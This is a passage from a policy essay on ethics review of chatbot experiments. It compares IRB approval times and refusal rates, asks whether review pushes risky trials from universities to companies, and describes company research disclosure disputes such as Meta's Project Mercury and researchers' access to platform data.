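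The same level of safeguards would apply to a full launch, except for research consent, which a company can't ask of everyone who will ever use a product. For a risky launch, the outside board would instead check the evidence from earlier tests and the plan for monitoring users. A team could remove an immediate danger at once and explain the change to the reviewer afterwards.

Companies would be tempted to put risky changes in the "no review" category. A regulator could discourage this by inspecting a random sample of their records and fining companies that misclassify tests. US law would have to change before a regulator could require all this of companies, but universities and companies could adopt parts of it voluntarily.

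A company doesn't need a review to change its "send" button from blue to green, but it might need one to change a button that reports harm or connects people to a crisis line. Making that button pale gray might lead fewer people to press it, so the company should at least get a quick review and count how many people still use it.

How much review a warmer tone needs depends on the size of the change. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, the median chatbot released in 2025 scored 0.28. Raising that to 0.35 would add less than 0.2 points to a ten-point rating of relationship-seeking. A quick review should be enough if the company tests a change that small on adults who already use the chatbot. The reviewer should also ask for a measure of flattery, because a warmer chatbot may become more sycophantic.

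An outside board should review a step up to 0.5, because attachment was strongest at that dose in the UK trial. A professor who tested the smaller step on the same kind of users would also get a quick review. If the professor recruited people who had never used a companion chatbot, the trial would need outside review, since it might give them a new habit.

Testing a companion persona on teenagers needs outside review, whether a company or a professor runs the test. Either would need a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement, as well as staff ready to respond if a participant was in danger. The review board should first ask why the team can't compare the companion that teenagers already use with a less personal version. If the new persona is meant to create a stronger bond, the board should probably refuse the test.

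If testing a persona on 500 closely monitored teenagers is too dangerous, the company must not be free to release it to every teenager on its service, because it is also too dangerous to launch it to millions whom nobody is monitoring.

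## Whether unequal review pushes safety research out of universities

If a professor has to wait for an ethics board and a company doesn't, researchers may give up on risky chatbot trials or take them to companies, and the public may learn less about which chatbots hurt people. This argument depends on three claims:

1. Ethics review delays or blocks university trials that expose people to suspect chatbots.
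2. Researchers respond by dropping those trials or by moving to companies.
3. The research that companies publish doesn't make up for the loss.

Nobody seems to have measured any of this directly for chatbot trials. There are good figures on how long review boards generally take to review studies, and court cases have revealed a lot about how one large company handled its research, but there is almost no evidence on why chatbot researchers choose the studies and jobs they do.

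### How long approval takes

Many US institutions publish their IRBs' turnaround times. The accreditor AAHRPP collects such figures from the organizations it accredits (*Metrics on HRPP Performance*). Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* lists AAHRPP's medians beside the university's own. The table adds figures from the University of Michigan (2026), Mount Sinai's *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* and UT Southwestern, a medical center in Texas.

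| Institution | Period | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditor's median | — | 42 days | 18 days | 10 days |
| Indiana University | Three quarters, July 2024 to March 2025 | 14 to 39 | 17 to 22.5 | 9 to 13 |
| University of Michigan, health and behavioral sciences | Fiscal year 2025 | — | 33 | 10.5 |
| Mount Sinai | January to March 2025 | 71 | 47 | — |
| UT Southwestern | Monthly, December 2023 to December 2024 | 38 to 85 | 24 to 51 | 9 to 25 |

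These are median times from submission to approval, or the range of medians where an institution reports several. None of the institutions lists chatbot studies separately, and many of the studies at the two medical centers have little in common with a chatbot trial. Review times can also change quickly at a single board. Michigan's median for expedited studies rose from 18 days in fiscal year 2024 to 33 days a year later.

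A month-long trial of a manipulative chatbot would probably go to the full board, so its researchers should expect to wait about six weeks, or up to three months at a slow board. A six-week wait is inconvenient, but it wouldn't make the results obsolete. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots' ratings for relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. At that rate, a typical chatbot's rating would rise by about 0.1 points in six weeks.

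Median approval times don't show how long the slowest reviews take. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes a network of genetics projects whose approvals took between 11 and 90 business days. One related study still had no approval after seven months and two resubmissions. During a delay that long, a company might replace the chatbot model that a research team planned to test.

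The official figures also leave out the time researchers spend preparing an application. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study of hospital improvement through 14 IRBs. The boards took 14 days on average, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit the paperwork. In the genetics network, the median preparation time was 60 days. Some of that work is deciding what to measure and how, which any team would have to do without ethics review, but some of it is guessing what a board will want.

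It is hard to guess how a board will handle a study because boards differ. In Patel and colleagues' study, 12 of the 14 IRBs used expedited review and two sent the same project to a full board meeting. Eleven sites had to document participants' consent and three did not. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two protocols sent to a total of 34 boards. None of the boards objected to either study, but their decisions took from 0 to 130 days. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, approval of an observational study of brain injury took from one to 535 days, with a median of 114.

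This kind of inconsistency mainly hurts studies that need approval in many places. An online chatbot trial can often recruit across a whole country with one board's approval, so the team faces one unpredictable decision instead of 14. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* cites an earlier survey in which boards with many applications and experienced staff approved studies faster. Few boards have seen many trials that expose people to harmful chatbot behavior, so reviews of these trials may be slower than average, but nobody has published figures on how long they take.

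### How often boards refuse

Outright refusals seem rare in some places and common in others. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* examined 1,143 medical protocols from 1994. Committees rejected 16, and researchers withdrew another 48 before approval. Committees approved only 31 percent of the protocols in the main analysis without requesting changes. By contrast, *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* reports that one board failed to approve 56 of the 215 proposals it decided on over five years, or 26 percent.

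A low refusal rate proves little, because researchers who expect a refusal may withdraw first. In the French figures, withdrawals were three times as common as rejections. UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), from the University of Colorado's campus in Colorado Springs, reports that 4 percent of applications were withdrawn but gives no reasons. Some of those researchers may have lost their funding or changed their minds. No count includes the studies that researchers never submitted because they assumed the board would say no.

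Researchers who work with chatbots have described difficulties but haven't quantified them. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested an AI system that interviews people about their mental health. They report that the University of Tehran approved the study only after an "extended" review, because nobody could specify in advance where a free conversation would go or how sensitive it would become. They don't report how long the review took, so it can't be compared with the medians above.

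The committee had good reason to be careful. Of the 113 interviews that were either completed or stopped for safety, six were stopped, three at the participant's request and three because the AI detected danger. Psychologists who later read the transcripts also found problems with crisis handling in two of the 101 interviews analyzed. Even after the long review, the study's records don't show whether a human ever followed up with the people whose interviews were stopped. The study was trying to build a helpful tool, so a team planning to make a chatbot manipulative should expect at least as many questions.

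Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues (2025) complain more generally, in *Public Discourse Sandbox*, that IRB approval is hard to get for experiments on live social media because the risks are so unpredictable. They offer no data on refusals, but their work illustrates how researchers may adapt. They built a private social network where people agree to be studied and know that some accounts may be bots.

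### Whether researchers give up or leave

No one appears to have surveyed chatbot researchers about whether ethics review made them drop a trial or change jobs. Facebook and the University of Zurich both moved toward stricter review after controversies over their secret experiments, but showing that this discouraged researchers would require a count of similar experiments before and after the change, and no such count seems to exist.

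Career data for AI in general point to causes other than ethics review. According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with about a fifth in 2004. Most of them write software and never need an IRB's approval. The trend also began long before companion chatbots became popular, so the review of chatbot trials can't have caused it, although review could still matter for the few researchers who run those trials.

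The published trials are the best evidence that universities can still do this work. University researchers took part in at least four of the six trials compared earlier, including the month-long UK trial that tested five levels of friendliness. The IRBs at Yale and Columbia even exempted an eight-week trial of covert political persuasion. If review made such trials nearly impossible, so many probably would not have gotten through in two years.

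Published trials are a biased sample, though, because a trial that a board blocked doesn't produce a paper. None of the six trials was designed to study teenagers, and none recruited people in crisis. Boards may have prevented such studies, but researchers may also have decided against them. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, themselves ruled out varying the severity of participants' problems, without a university IRB telling them to.

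The risk level of the missing trials also matters. If a board stops a team from exposing teenagers to a manipulative chatbot for a month, the public loses some knowledge, but the system has probably worked as it should. The complaint about review is strongest when a board delays a low-risk study for months or researchers abandon one because of the paperwork.

Researchers can also work with a company without leaving their university. In Facebook's experiment on emotions, this let a Cornell professor avoid IRB review of the experiment itself. But the MIT researchers who worked with OpenAI on their month-long ChatGPT trial went to an IRB anyway, so they must have had other reasons to work with a company.

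### Users, money and models

One obvious reason is that companies already have users. A university team has to recruit and pay its participants, and the cost rises quickly with the size of the trial. Cheng and colleagues paid $4 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, 2,000 people who each had twenty ten-minute conversations would cost

2,000 × 20 × $2 = $80,000

Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a doubling of suicidal warning signs would take about 7,400 people per arm. Paying the participants would cost roughly $590,000, not including staff, clinicians or the recruitment platform's fees. A company that runs the same comparison as an A/B test doesn't pay its users.

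Computing is much cheaper for a trial of this kind. Mohammadi and colleagues spent about 11 cents on AI fees for each interview with the more elaborate of their two systems. At that price, the 40,000 conversations in the smaller trial would cost about $4,500. Costs would differ for longer conversations or for a model run on the team's own computers, and training a new model would be far more expensive. But for a trial that uses an existing chatbot, computing costs are unlikely to drive researchers away.

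Funding probably matters more. In December 2026, the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* announced a chatbot safety project with Carnegie Mellon University, supported by a $100,000 gift from Google. Companies sometimes help keep safety research in universities through such gifts, but this one is small next to the costs above, since paying the participants in a single 2,000-person trial would use most of it. A university that relies on gifts from chatbot companies may also hesitate to run a trial that could embarrass one.

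Access to models is another constraint. Kirk and colleagues needed an open model to set friendliness at precise levels. Outsiders normally can't do that with a commercial model such as GPT-4o. They can give it written instructions, but only the company can alter the model itself or find out exactly what changed in the latest update.

These explanations can all be true at once. A researcher might join a company for the salary, discover that its users make large experiments possible, and also be glad to avoid the IRB. But abolishing ethics review would not give a university more users, money or access to commercial models.

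### What companies publish about chatbots

Companies publish some useful research on chatbots. OpenAI has described how it came to release a sycophantic model and estimated how many users show signs of crisis. Google DeepMind published its trial of personalized relationship advice. But companies choose what to release and when, which affects what readers can learn.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe two examples. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of how its models responded to users at risk of suicide or self-harm in conversations of up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good responses as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a weakness, but it did so once it had a better model to show. Two months later, Anthropic published only overall scores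 from its own tests of long conversations, so readers couldn't see whether its models also got worse as a conversation continued.

Both companies measured the chatbot's replies, not what happened to people. Morrin and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because two people can type similar messages in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. To find out whether a chatbot harms people, researchers need to know things like how certain a user became, how they slept that night and whether they later went to hospital.

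Companies could measure some of this with A/B tests, but they rarely publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many included a measure of harm.

### Meta's halted study

The best-known case of withheld research is Project Mercury, an unpublished Meta study in which people reported feeling better after a week without Facebook. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes the allegations of lawyers suing Meta for US school districts. They allege that Meta staff dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, while one employee privately insisted that it was valid. They also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

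According to LegalReader, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Project Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects". People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after quitting, regardless of its actual effect. Stone said the pilot failed to solve this problem, so Meta stopped. Fast Company also quotes him as saying that the result matched other published studies and showed nothing about the actual effect of using the platform.

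Expectation effects are a real problem, and the remark about the media narrative may be another way of describing them, so it doesn't prove bad faith. But a flawed study can still be worth publishing with a clear warning. Zhao and colleagues' participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and the researchers published anyway, so readers can judge the flaw. If Project Mercury only confirmed what other studies had found, Meta would have lost little by publishing too. When the accusations became public, outsiders couldn't check either side's account, because the internal documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

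### Who controls the results

Former employees have accused Meta of blocking and editing research, as well as leaving studies unpublished. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), a former Meta researcher told the US Senate that company lawyers had reviewed all research on sensitive subjects. He wrote that they blocked some studies because knowing the answer would be "risky" for Meta, and that they edited the results in nearly every report he published after a colleague, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. Another whistleblower, Savage (2025), gave a similar account.

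Meta denied that its lawyers edit results and said there was nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual reality products since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had conducted many of those studies themselves. The number of approved studies can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show which questions the lawyers ruled out or what they removed.

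Evidence from a trial in August 2026 makes the whistleblowers' account more believable. States suing Meta showed the jury an internal chat about a presentation on well-being for Instagram's leaders. In it, MLex (2026) reports, an employee passed on a lawyer's instruction to make sure the slides created no "litigation exposure risk" for two executives. According to Law360's *'News To Me'*, lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before Instagram's chief executive saw it, and he told the court he had not known this. Another Meta employee disputed that the lawyers' wording changes were significant. If the states are right, the lawyers hid the research even from the chief executive, who was best placed to act on it.

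Lawyers suing the company selected this evidence, which comes from one company's social media business. Chatbot companies may behave better. Currier quotes a March 2026 CNBC report that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in researchers who study the effects of their models. But the same report describes how Meta's internal research became a liability in court. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had found against Meta that spring. A chatbot company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to study whether a product makes people dependent.

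Meta has also defended keeping research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that one of the company's senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury that published research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". This does happen, as with the MIT trial of ChatGPT, which is best known for a link between heavy use and loneliness that its design couldn't explain. But other researchers can point out that mistake only because the paper describes the design. If a company keeps a study secret and the result leaks anyway, nobody outside the company can correct a misreading.

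### What outsiders can and cannot get

Without a company's help, outside researchers can recruit people, give them a chatbot and measure what happens, but they can't randomly assign a million ordinary users to two versions of ChatGPT. They usually don't know whether the company has included a participant who uses the commercial product at home in one of its own tests, or how often a rare crisis happens among all users. If 50 people report a breakdown after using a chatbot, researchers can't calculate a rate unless they know how many similar people used it without having a breakdown.

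Companies lack important information too. OpenAI can see that someone wrote about suicide, but it normally can't see whether that person was later admitted to hospital. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases and ask patients to donate their transcripts, which researchers would link to health records. Participants could also join low-risk, supervised experiments that compare, for example, different levels of sycophancy. This would give universities data that companies don't have, although patients who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse.

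The European Union has the strongest general rules on data access. Under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request nonpublic data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern serious risks to society, including harm to mental well-being. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. A national regulator decides on each request, and the company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025, and they list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request.

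These rules fit chatbots poorly. They apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. A chatbot built into a designated social network has a better chance of being covered than one with its own app, and a companion app with five million European users is too small, however risky it is. Even where the rules apply, they let researchers see data but not run their own experiments. If a company never measured loneliness in its A/B tests, a researcher can't obtain results on loneliness.

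European users also have the right to a copy of their personal data, so they can give researchers their own conversations. This requires no cooperation from the company beyond what the law demands, but researchers get conversations only from people who volunteer.

Researchers in the United States have no comparable general right to company data. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) asked Congress in November 2025 to require chatbot developers to publish standard reports of harm, and to give vetted researchers more access to chatbot training data. California's companion chatbot law already requires annual reports on how often companies refer users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the chatbot has become better at noticing them, so these reports can't replace a trial.

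Lawsuits sometimes force companies to disclose more. In a case about social media, the highest court in Washington, D.C., let stand orders that Meta hand over communications about its research on young users, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. Outside researchers can also supply evidence, as a director of the NYU Center for Cybersecurity and an affiliated research center did for the New Mexico trial against Meta, according to the Center's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). But courts usually step in only after someone claims to have been hurt, and the documents can stay sealed for years.

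### Records that would settle the question

Universities already hold many of the records needed to find out whether review drives chatbot trials away. For each chatbot study, they could publish the submission date, the type of review, the changes the board required and the final decision. If the researchers withdrew, the university could ask why, and whether they dropped the study, redesigned it or took it to a company. A separate anonymous survey would have to cover ideas researchers never submitted.

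One university wouldn't have enough cases to show whether researchers withdraw chatbot exposure trials more often than ordinary studies. If they withdraw 4 percent of ordinary studies, as at UCCS, but 12 percent of chatbot exposure trials, detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take about 180 studies of each kind. UCCS approved only 152 new applications in a year, on all subjects, so many universities would have to pool their records.

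Looking at which researchers move to companies would also help to separate the explanations. If ethics review is the main cause, companies should mostly attract researchers whose experiments are risky enough to need full board review. If access to data matters more, companies should attract just as many researchers who study existing chat logs, even though those studies often get lighter review. High salaries should attract AI researchers of every kind, including those who never study people.

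The March 2026 change that left universities to set their own policy for research without federal funding may provide a natural experiment if some universities relax review for chatbot trials paid for by charities or companies and others don't. If exposure trials then become more common at the universities that relaxed review, compared with the trend before the change, review was probably holding such trials back. If the numbers stay the same, universities would do better to look for money and access to data than to weaken their ethics boards.
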